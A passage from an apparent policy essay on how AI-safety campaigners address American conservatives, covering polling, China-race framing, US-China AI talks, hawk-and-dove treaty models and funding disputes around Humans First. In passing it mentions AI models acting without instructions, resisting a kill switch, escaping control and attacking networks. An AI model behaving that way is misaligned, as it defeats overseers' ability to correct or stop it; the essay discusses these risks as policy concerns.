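
That half matters in the dispute over preemption. These voters reject a ban on state laws without a federal replacement, such as the moratorium the Senate removed in July 2025. But they might accept a federal law that replaced state rules, and the question did not specify how strict that law would have to be. The White House might therefore win some of them over with a national framework, even a weak one.

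The Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who favour preemption and more likely to support those who would protect children from AI. This fits the administration's offer to exempt child-safety laws from preemption.

Voters' answers about hypothetical candidates predict real votes poorly, because an election involves many other issues. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a study by Bryson Gillette in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Those voters could still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment among important problems.

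AI has received far more attention since then. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, October 2026) summarised a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters held that view and wanted new regulations. But people who want the government to do more still may not vote on the issue.

### Does loss of control need a disguise?

No single frame works best for every conservative audience, and the evidence for matching frames to audiences is uneven.

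| Audience | Message with the best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction | Jobs and children still ranked higher overall |
| Conservatives wary of regulation | A real incident, followed by specific rules instead of "more regulation" | Focus groups of unknown size |
| Conservative men worried about China | An agreement that binds both countries | A few participants in the same groups |
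| Women and people over 65 | Harm to children | A choice between messages, not a change of mind |
| People who start out optimistic about AI's effect on jobs | AI threatens jobs | The effect on policy views had gone about two months later |

Campaigners can still talk openly about loss of control. Large majorities of Republicans endorse the concern when it is stated plainly, and the account that seems to have persuaded conservatives in the dial tests was about models acting without instructions. The executives' warnings failed with conservatives because they did not make a catastrophe plausible, not because the subject was taboo. A campaigner can therefore open with children or jobs, describe what happened at Hugging Face, and then state the fear of losing control. Engagious recommends much the same order.

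Substitution may be enough for a campaigner who wants only particular rules. Participants in Engagious's first round supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But somebody who supports a kill switch without believing that AI could escape control has little reason to ask whether the switch would work on a system that resists it. Campaigners who want people to ask that question need them to have heard the argument that AI could escape control.

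## What the framing costs in international cooperation

Some conservative men in the Engagious groups wanted an AI agreement that binds China as well as America. Campaigners who use fear of China to persuade them may make that agreement harder to reach, because they also give their audience reasons not to deal with Beijing. The evidence for this effect is mixed. American officials have attacked the idea of consulting Chinese experts and rejected global rules, but their administration opened AI talks with Beijing in 2026. Research on arms control also suggests that a president with a hawkish reputation can win approval for an agreement more easily than a dovish one.

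### Race talk and its dangers

The worry is older than the reframing campaign. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a real race to develop AI and the habit of describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead, but accepted that the race rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that talk of an "AI arms race" reflected a misunderstanding of the risks of AI and created new risks.

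Later work supports the domestic half of this warning. Abiri's 2025 paper documents companies using the race with China to argue against state AI laws, which is close to the corner-cutting that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. The diplomatic half is harder to test and consists of several separate claims.

Campaigners who argue only from fear of China leave out the main reason for a treaty, which is the fear of losing control of AI. That fear is a reason to limit both countries, whereas fear of a China with powerful AI is no reason to sign a treaty that lets China keep it.

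Nationalist language may also make concessions look like betrayal, since in a race the side that slows down helps its opponent. Some direct evidence comes from Washington, where a cabinet member attacked a senator for listening to foreign researchers.

Beijing could also conclude that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave Beijing some grounds for that suspicion when it asked for tougher chip controls and suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute might help enforce them. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the institute's purpose was to prevent accidents or to contain China. But this is a prediction, not a documented reaction.

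The harm to alliances is partly documented. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, so citizens of allied countries lost access to the two models. Whether this made any ally less willing to join an American-led agreement is not yet known.

The closest experimental evidence on hostile language comes from military crises. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) reports a survey experiment in which aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader raised the approval that a president could expect from war and made compromise less valuable to him. For AI, this suggests that hostile American rhetoric about China would damage cooperation most if Beijing replied in kind, because American voters would then reward compromise less. In some of the experiment's conflicts, voters also favoured equal divisions of whatever was in dispute, which lends some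 support to reciprocal limits.

### Sanders, Bessent and the Chinese researchers

In April 2026, Bernie Sanders held an event at the Capitol with AI researchers from the United States and China. He said that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of the technology. David Krueger of the University of Montreal compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and estimated that companies could build it within five years. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regretted that the international response had been "not very effective".

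Before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals" to instruct Americans on AI regulation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard".

Sanders used "safety" to mean whether people could control AI, while Bessent used it to mean which government would write the rules. If the objection is to the speakers' nationality, nobody has to answer their arguments. Bessent's rule also applies to every country other than the United States, so it excludes Britain and Japan as well as China.

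Xue called the narrative of a two-country race "inaccurate" in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, and described a global race to build a safe and reliable model. He acknowledged a real rivalry between the two countries but wanted "safe zones" where they could still cooperate on AI safety. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it made "absolutely no sense" to use competition with China as a reason to let companies profit from chatbots that harm young people.

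Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI courts conservatives, took a position between Sanders and Bessent. He used nationalist language without ruling out negotiations, telling Axios that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary and that Washington must talk to it "from a position of strength".

The dispute shows that a politician who publicly consults Chinese experts can expect attacks on his loyalty, but not how many others stayed silent for that reason. Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the risk, but many of his colleagues may just disagree with him. There is also no sign that Bessent got his argument from safety campaigners. Hostility to China was already common in both parties, so campaigners who adopt it are responsible only for what they add to it and for no longer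 arguing against it.

### The United Nations and the G20

Michael Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance at the United Nations in September 2025 is the clearest documented obstacle to a worldwide agreement. A UN treaty could still go ahead, but it would not bind the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. Here, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the language from that of the policy behind it, because an administration that wanted to avoid international commitments would probably have refused whatever language it used.

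The United States still takes part in some international forums. *US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026) reports that every member of the G20, including China, endorsed a set of "Carolina Principles" on 1 and 2 September 2026. It says that Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the discussions, and that the non-binding text advises governments to apply each industry's existing rules to AI rather than create new AI regulators. The article appears to be machine-written, so it is a weak source.

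If that account is right, Washington got China and its own allies to endorse a common text despite using nationalist language at home. But that text gives governments a reason to build fewer institutions. A treaty on superintelligence would need a body to inspect data centres in at least two countries, which existing regulators of banks or medicines could not easily do. The principles seem to concern domestic regulation, so they would not forbid such a body, but an official who opposed one could quote them.

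### Talks with Beijing

The best evidence against serious harm to diplomacy is that the two governments are talking. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, within weeks of Bessent's attack, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument gives nationalists a reason to support dialogue, but it could also make Chinese officials more guarded if they suspect that Washington wants to use the talks to learn their country's weaknesses.

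China and the United States held a first session of talks on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments agreed during the visit to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

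Each government described the agreement in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The American name shows that a change of words can let a president who called AI risk a hoax discuss that risk with China. It isn't evidence that the talks concern systems far beyond human ability, because Trump habitually calls all AI "super intelligence".

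The two sides also set up the channel despite years of rhetoric about an AI race and a US government accusation, earlier the same month, that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale.

But the announced terms for the dialogue and the incident channel require neither government to limit what its companies build or to admit inspectors. The channel could still matter in a crisis, for example if an escaped model attacked Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide whether Washington had ordered it. A treaty that stopped development would require far more trust, and the harm nationalist framing does to cooperation may not appear until somebody proposes one.

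### Why a hawk's treaty costs less

An old saying holds that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a fierce anti-communist of being soft. By this reasoning, a nationalist president who adopts AI safety is the most likely to deliver a treaty, and winning over nationalists is the most useful work campaigners can do.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turned the idea into a formal model of how a president gets an arms treaty approved. Each politician's satisfaction is given by this formula:

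(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that America spends on the military, and *f* is the rival's share. The first part is what America has left for other things, and the second is what it gains from being stronger than its rival. The number *g* measures how much the politician values that gain, so it is high for hawks and low for doves.

Suppose America spends 15% and its rival 10%, and a treaty would cut both by five percentage points. These illustrative numbers do not come from Kreps and her co-authors.

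| Politician | No treaty | Both sides comply | Only America complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so a senator who knows less than the president can treat a hawk's signature as evidence that the rival will comply. A dovish president gains slightly even if the rival cheats, because she wanted to cut spending anyway, so the senator can't infer from her signature whether the rival will comply.

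Sanders's bill would pause advanced American AI development without waiting for China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). If Sanders negotiated a treaty, doubtful senators would suspect he would have signed it whatever China intended.

In the model, a dovish president can solve the problem by winning the support of a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows as much as the president. That senator will usually want something in return, such as more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know the president traded concessions for it, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse a dangerous treaty. The ratification premium is the extra concessions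 that doves make.

Kreps and colleagues then compared two pairs of nuclear agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Result in the Senate | What the president conceded at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | Weapons programmes that the administration mostly wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Withdrawn before a vote | A rise in defence spending of about 4% |
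| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Approved unanimously | Very little |
| New START, signed under Obama | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish fellow Democrat, who asked for defence increases of 4 to 5% instead of Carter's proposed 3%. Carter had largely given way by mid-December 1979, and then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Obama spent more than a year courting the Republican senator Jon Kyl, who withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept its funding offer open and found another Republican, Bob Corker, to endorse the treaty.

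Four cases can't isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Relations with Russia were warmer in 2002 than in 2010, after Russia had invaded Georgia, and Republican senators had partisan reasons to deny Obama a success. Even without a treaty, some of the $85 billion would have gone to nuclear weapons. Still, New START was modest and similar to the treaty it replaced, so its terms don't easily explain the difference between a unanimous vote and 71–26.

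An AI treaty would probably require more concessions from any president than these treaties did. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups get involved in arms control, whereas on subjects such as trade they lobby Congress, demand their own concessions and reduce the president's information advantage. AI companies already lobby on a large scale. The usual kind of concession could also weaken the treaty. A president might win votes for a ban on superintelligence by offering more money for military AI, and if the same research also advanced superintelligence, that funding would undo part of the treaty.

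### What voters forgive

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying that only Nixon could go to China on the public. In April and May 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults to read about an imaginary president in 2027, during a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. In half the stories the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he left things as they were.

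*Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020) reports that withdrawal raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12. When participants then read that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost it. When they read that China had taken advantage, both lost approval, but the dove lost more. Participants were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and more likely to see a hawk who made one as a moderate.

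This is strong evidence of a hawk's advantage in a scenario much like the one campaigners care about. But even the hawk was penalized for moving first. His gesture was one-sided, whereas a treaty would require something of China from the start. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more Republicans supported shared international safety standards than opposed them, so the penalty for a reciprocal agreement on AI might be smaller.

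Voters may also matter less than the experiment suggests. Kreps and colleagues cite a survey from December 2010, just before the vote on New START, in which 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. An AI agreement would probably attract more attention, because far more people use AI than think about nuclear warheads.

In a November 2019 follow-up by Mattes and Weeks, the 1,455 participants were generally less willing to accept reconciliation when the *foreign* leader was a hawk, because they did not trust the other country to honor the agreement. A nationalist campaigner who portrays Xi as an implacable enemy may therefore reduce support for a deal even when an American hawk proposes it.

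### Nixon and Reagan needed partners

Ronald Reagan's example may be less encouraging than it seems, because the Soviet leader he negotiated with, Mikhail Gorbachev, was a dove. Reagan began his presidency as a hard-liner and ended it as a supporter of arms control, and the Senate approved his 1987 missile treaty with Gorbachev by 93 votes to 5. But *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) argues that Gorbachev's willingness to compromise contributed at least as much to ending the Cold War as Reagan's reputation did.

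According to Goldfien, a hawk's credibility matters where leaders face elections, because voters know less than their leaders and need reassurance. An autocrat has no voters to reassure, so his willingness to reach an agreement matters most. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Goldfien finds this pattern in the Cold War and in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Because he chose two successes, his cases show how such pairs reach peace but not how often they fail.

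Nixon's trip to China fits the American half of the theory. Mao Zedong told him he "preferred rightists", since they can do what the left only talks about. But Nixon did not rely on his reputation alone. Before his 1972 summit in Moscow, he told Henry Kissinger that talking to the hawks was a priority, and his administration later backed a hawkish senator's demand for equal limits in any future agreement.

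The theory doesn't settle whether Xi wants limits on AI enough to cooperate as Gorbachev did, and a dialogue that requires no concessions from him is weak evidence that he does. Goldfien studied how whole rivalries end, so it is also unclear whether a narrow agreement on one technology would need so willing a partner.

The other question is whether Trump is the right kind of hawk. Scholars disagreed about this in 2018, when Trump was preparing to meet North Korea's leader. Mattes and Weeks (2018) thought his reputation could help him sell a deal. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz replied in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage* that American politics had become more complicated since Nixon. On AI, Trump's dislike of regulation may matter as much as his toughness on China. If a president who dismissed AI risk as a hoax signed a treaty to limit it, few people could think he had wanted one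 all along.

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the most hawkish presidents never reach a treaty, because the largest cut they would accept is smaller than the rival's minimum. Moderate hawks, who distrust the rival but would sign if the terms were safe, have the advantage. A more hawkish Senate doesn't help either, since hawkish senators accept smaller cuts even from a rival that complies. Campaigners who spread fear of China widely may therefore help a future president look tough while shrinking the agreement that the Senate would approve.

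### Which arguments leave room for a deal

A campaigner can choose nationalist arguments that do not rule out a treaty. Each argument in the table is rated by whether someone who accepts it could also accept equal, verified limits on the United States and China.

| Argument | Who has made a version of it | Room for a verified deal? |
|---|---|---|
| America must dominate AI | America First Policy Institute | Only if the goal leaves out superintelligence |
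| Washington alone should set the global standard | Bessent | No |
| No global body should govern AI | Kratsios | Yes, if each government enforces the limits itself |
| America should not stop while China continues | ITIF | Yes, because the objection is to stopping alone |
| Talks tell us what China is doing | Former US officials | Yes, though China may reveal less |
| Negotiate from a position of strength | Steinhauser | Yes |

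These judgements are about what the arguments imply, not what their proponents want. ITIF, for instance, also opposes a ban on advanced AI for other reasons, and would probably oppose one even if China signed it.

The dominance framing is the hardest to reconcile with international cooperation. A mutual halt agreed while America is ahead could preserve its lead, so a nationalist might support one. But China would be agreeing to stay behind, and would have little reason to sign unless it feared losing control of AI more than it minded being second. An American negotiator would therefore have to persuade China by talking about loss of control, even if voters at home had heard only about winning.

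Bessent's position rules out even equal limits, because they would give China a say in the standard. A president who had campaigned on that position could still change his mind, as Reagan did, but he would have to persuade supporters he had taught to see any shared rule as a defeat. His reputation as a hawk would help only if they believed he had got something in return.

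## What the framing costs in credibility

A nationalist president can persuade his supporters to accept an AI treaty only if they trust his motives, and campaigners who use nationalist language need the same trust. These campaigners are accused of hiding who pays them, not believing what they say, and driving away existing allies. The first accusation is partly true of Humans First and has hurt it the most. There is less evidence for the other two.

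### Who set up Humans First

Joe Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, while he was working for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. By Allen's account, they began discussing a new movement that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, registered it in California. Transformer reports that members of the centre also asked Brendan Steinhauser and others to suggest a leader for the movement's conservative half, and that Steinhauser suggested Amy Kremer. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the liberal half.

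The group went public in March as a cross-party movement. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of about 75 people in a Manhattan church. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, had come from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. The group's main campaign then asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies. The Washington Examiner reported that the group relaunched a month later as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge.

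Kremer says the joint structure did not work. In Transformer's view, attacks from the right also played a significant part, because Trump listened to several of the critics. Allen disliked the partisan split and left. McCoy helped turn the liberal half into a separate organisation, then also left.

### The astroturfing charge

In March, before the relaunch, Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means making a campaign funded or organised from above look like a spontaneous grassroots movement. He made the accusation in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good, and many of its members have long worried about AI. Schachtel argued that EA donors had no standing with conservatives, so they had built a group that did not look like theirs.

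During the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the essay and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views. The link to effective altruism is damaging in Republican politics because the administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

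Schachtel was largely right about the group's origins. The people who registered it worked for the Center for AI Safety, and he found no mention of them on its website. He also wrote that the centre had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counts more than $10.5 million up to early 2024, so both figures may be correct.

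But the organisers did not hide the connection from reporters who asked. Ornstein told NBC News in March that the centre had incubated Humans First and lent it money, and an organiser at the same meeting told Spitfire News about the incubation. Schachtel mainly accused the group of existing to censor, but he quoted no proposal from Humans First or the centre to restrict political speech. He also accepted that Bannon's fears about AI might be genuine.

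Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the centre money for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Nobody has shown otherwise, but the loan came from a centre that his foundation had funded. In August the group had still not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. Her account of the timing is doubtful too, since Steinhauser says people at the centre came to him looking for a conservative leader.

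After the relaunch, critics focused on who was taking part. Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that the group used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. He also cited NBC's March description of the cross-party group as if it applied to the relaunched one. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) repeated a Fox News finding that Green Party figures had organised some of the group's protests and that several drew small crowds.

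These facts cast more doubt on the label "conservative" than on the label "grassroots". Transformer's reporter went to a protest in New Jersey and met more than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a data centre near their homes, so their anger was genuine. But a group that relies on such crowds can't cite them as proof that Trump's base agrees with it.

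In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House". The charge of astroturfing may have contributed, but so may the group's campaign against the data centres Trump wants built. Conservative media still covered the group. In September, Toldi's *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I* (2026) featured it on Fox News Radio. A month later, Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026) reported on its "America First AI Policy" platform.

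### The accusers' figures and interests

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, gave much larger figures. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April (Bull Moose Project, *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, 2026), describes a small network of donors that has already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

The $5.9 billion is not the amount spent on AI safety. About two-thirds of it appears to be the $3.9 billion in grants that Coefficient Giving has made for all purposes, including malaria prevention and animal welfare. The $12 million that Schachtel reported for the Center for AI Safety would be about 0.3% of those grants. The list of donors includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who invests in AI companies and usually argues for optimism about the technology.

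The claims became broader as people repeated them. The report put political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of the total, and said 99.8% of it went to Democrats. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, then described the whole total, rounded up to $6 billion, as spending to support Democrats and left-wing causes. He also applied the 99.8% figure to a different group, Anthropic's founders, board and employees. A New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* cited the total as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune".

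The report still makes one fair point. It says Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, so a Republican has good reason to ask why a centre he helped fund started a movement that now calls itself conservative. In 2021, Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, offered a sensible standard, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. He saw "nothing inherently wrong" with conservatives taking liberal money, and worried only when they then moved left. Nobody has shown that the loan changed Kremer's views.

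Schachtel has interests of his own. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies him as senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reports that the group claimed to have $100 million and does not have to name its donors. Sacks welcomed its launch at the end of March, the same month he publicised Schachtel's essay. Whether Schachtel already worked there is unclear.

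Model Republic, itself a critic of the AI industry, also traced links in social media posts and concluded that a marketing firm had probably paid influencers to promote his articles, mostly without disclosing the payment. The firm declined to comment.

The Bull Moose Project looks less like an industry front. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bull Moose Project*, the group urged candidates to refuse donations from Big Tech and wanted antitrust action against Apple. But it is the same kind of non-profit as Innovation Council Action and can also keep its donors secret. Its report calls for "aggressive federal preemption" of state laws, which much of the AI industry also wants.

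Secrecy about money is common on both sides.

| Group | Position on AI rules | What the public knows about its money | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | For | The Center for AI Safety lent it start-up money | Size of the loan; any other donors |
| Public First Action | For | Anthropic gave $20 million | The source of at least $30 million more |
| Build American AI | Against most | It spent over $500,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups | Its donors |
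| Innovation Council Action | Against most | It claimed to have $100 million | Its donors |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash and had named only Anthropic as a donor, though it had no legal duty to name any donor. The charge against Humans First fits Build American AI more closely. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that Build American AI had gathered most of its claimed 500,000 supporters through those advertisements, which asked people to help America "beat China".

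*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring AI safety or attacking the industry from a populist position spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms, against $27.9 million for the industry's allies. Those figures contradict Kremer's statement to Transformer that her side could never compete with the industry's money. They leave out lobbying, where the companies may still be far ahead, but campaigners can no longer present themselves simply as the poorer side.

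### Did Geoffrey Miller mean it?

Sincerity is harder to check than funding, but Miller publicly answered questions about his own. After his September 2025 talk to national conservatives, he posted the text online for effective altruists. One reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. The reader thought that if he didn't, it was manipulative to speak as though he shared his audience's fears.

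Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic. He did not object to genetic screening or reproductive technology, but he opposed replacing humanity with machines and thought transhumanists had come too close to people who would welcome it. He added that too many atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

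His answer settles the main point in his favour, since he told the conference the same thing he told everyone else, that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. His answer is less satisfactory on religion. In the talk he called AI developers "apostates to our faith" and ridiculed their atheism. He is agnostic, so saying "our faith" to a hall full of believers let them wrongly assume he shared it.

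Kaj Sotala raised a different problem on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where Miller posted the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). Sotala had expected to applaud an appeal to conservatives in their own language, but found that much of the talk demonised anyone connected with building AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had named "Rationalists", as many LessWrong users call themselves, among the people he said treat superintelligence as a god. Sotala expected the talk to make sympathetic listeners discount the people who had worked hardest on AI risk.

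Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". He thought technical safety research would not slow the industry, and said it often helped companies look responsible while they pressed ahead.

Stigma may well be effective against a company that needs to hire people and raise money. But Miller relies on the people he attacks, since earlier in the talk he supported his warning by citing hundreds of leading AI researchers and the heads of the main AI companies. A conservative who comes to see them as members of a godless cult has less reason to believe what they say about extinction.

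### Working with Bannon

Critics on the left worry mostly about who would enforce the laws they are helping to pass, as Spitfire News argued about child safety. Some also dislike their allies. Before the New Jersey protest, several progressives wrote to its local organiser, Renee Spaziani, worried that Humans First might stand for white nationalism or attacks on women's rights, but Spaziani went ahead with the protest. McCoy had told the Manhattan meeting that he would rather fight conservatives over other issues, but "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

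Large progressive organisations have signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside conservative ones. Its website lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America as backers, along with the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation, helped draft the declaration. She told The Verge that her union and the Future of Life Institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

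The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, also signed, although its president, Merve Hickok, has misgivings about the wider campaign. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that large sums going to opposing AI camps had polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

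Some people who already feared AI doubted that the new allies would stay. In an online discussion of Miller's conference, one critic said that an alliance with the Catholic Church would be acceptable, but that Trump's movement followed Trump. The critic expected many of these allies to leave if he decided that AI was good, and thought others might be satisfied with a chatbot that shared their politics.

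The critic's first prediction has so far been too pessimistic. After Trump called AI risk a hoax, Bannon still shared a stage with Bernie Sanders, and most Republicans still told pollsters that safety should come before innovation. But a poll of voters doesn't show whether politicians would be willing to defy a president.

Miller replied to such critics that the safety community leaned left and had shut conservatives out. He doubted that Anthropic would hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team, however capable. If he's right, the movement had been losing potential allies for years without noticing.

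Nobody has counted the people who left or stayed away because of Bannon. Few cases are known, and Allen's fits poorly with the argument against the alliance, because he left when Humans First stopped being a mix of left and right.

### When experts take sides

AI researchers would also lose credibility, though more slowly, if the public began to see them as partisans. The best evidence on this comes from another field. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later tested the effects in an experiment, published in 2023 as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. He randomly chose which of more than 4,000 Americans would read about the endorsement.

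Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also lost some trust in scientists generally, including those who had endorsed nobody. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that anyone changed their view of the candidates.

The result applies best to research organisations that sponsor partisan groups. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical work that it wants both parties to believe. Democrats may trust that work less if they learn that the centre's staff set up a group now chaired by an organiser of the January 6 rally, and Republicans may trust it less if they learn about Moskovitz's grants. Keeping research and campaigning in separate organisations helps only while few people know the organisations are linked.

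The *Nature* case applies poorly to a researcher who signs a statement with Bannon. *Nature* endorsed a candidate in a bitter election after long presenting itself as a neutral authority. A call for tests on AI models is a much weaker partisan signal, especially if Sanders has also signed. Election spending is closer to what *Nature* did, but Public First Action supports candidates from both parties.

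### Saying it plainly

Some campaigners would avoid much of this trouble by telling every audience that AI could kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading advocate of this approach, was focusing more on "awareness raising" than on research by August 2025, according to *the ai doomers are getting doomier*. In an essay that June, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued that listeners treat extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed to mention it, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a sensible and widely shared concern.

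Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who studies how AI might evade control, reached the same view by talking to strangers in bars and airports. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the field's jargon meant nothing to them, but "I think we might all die" made them ask for more. Their interest doesn't show that they agreed, and existential-risk messages ranked last in the Seismic survey. But the survey compared short texts, while Ladish was talking to people in person and plainly believed what he was saying.

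ControlAI has the largest published record of trying this with politicians. Leticia García, who ran its British briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to a frank warning and publicly endorse it.

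The politicians' support for the campaign doesn't show that frankness worked better than another approach would have. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who decline, and nobody briefed a comparable group about child safety or national security instead. Adding a name to a campaign also commits a politician to much less than voting for a bill that the party leadership opposes.

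The organisation's video figures have the same weakness. All the videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTuber drew 1.6 million. The difference shows the value of somebody else's audience but doesn't show which message changes minds. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science programme *SciShow*, whose best-known presenter, Hank Green, told the newspaper he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

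ControlAI is less blunt with the general public than its reputation suggests. Its guide *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to sequence their message, starting with whatever already worries the listener and introducing longer-term risks later. One of its sample openings compares AI with climate change, a poor choice for many conservatives. The guide also relies on warnings from company leaders, which failed with conservatives in the Engagious groups. So even campaigners who are entirely open about extinction need to know their audience.

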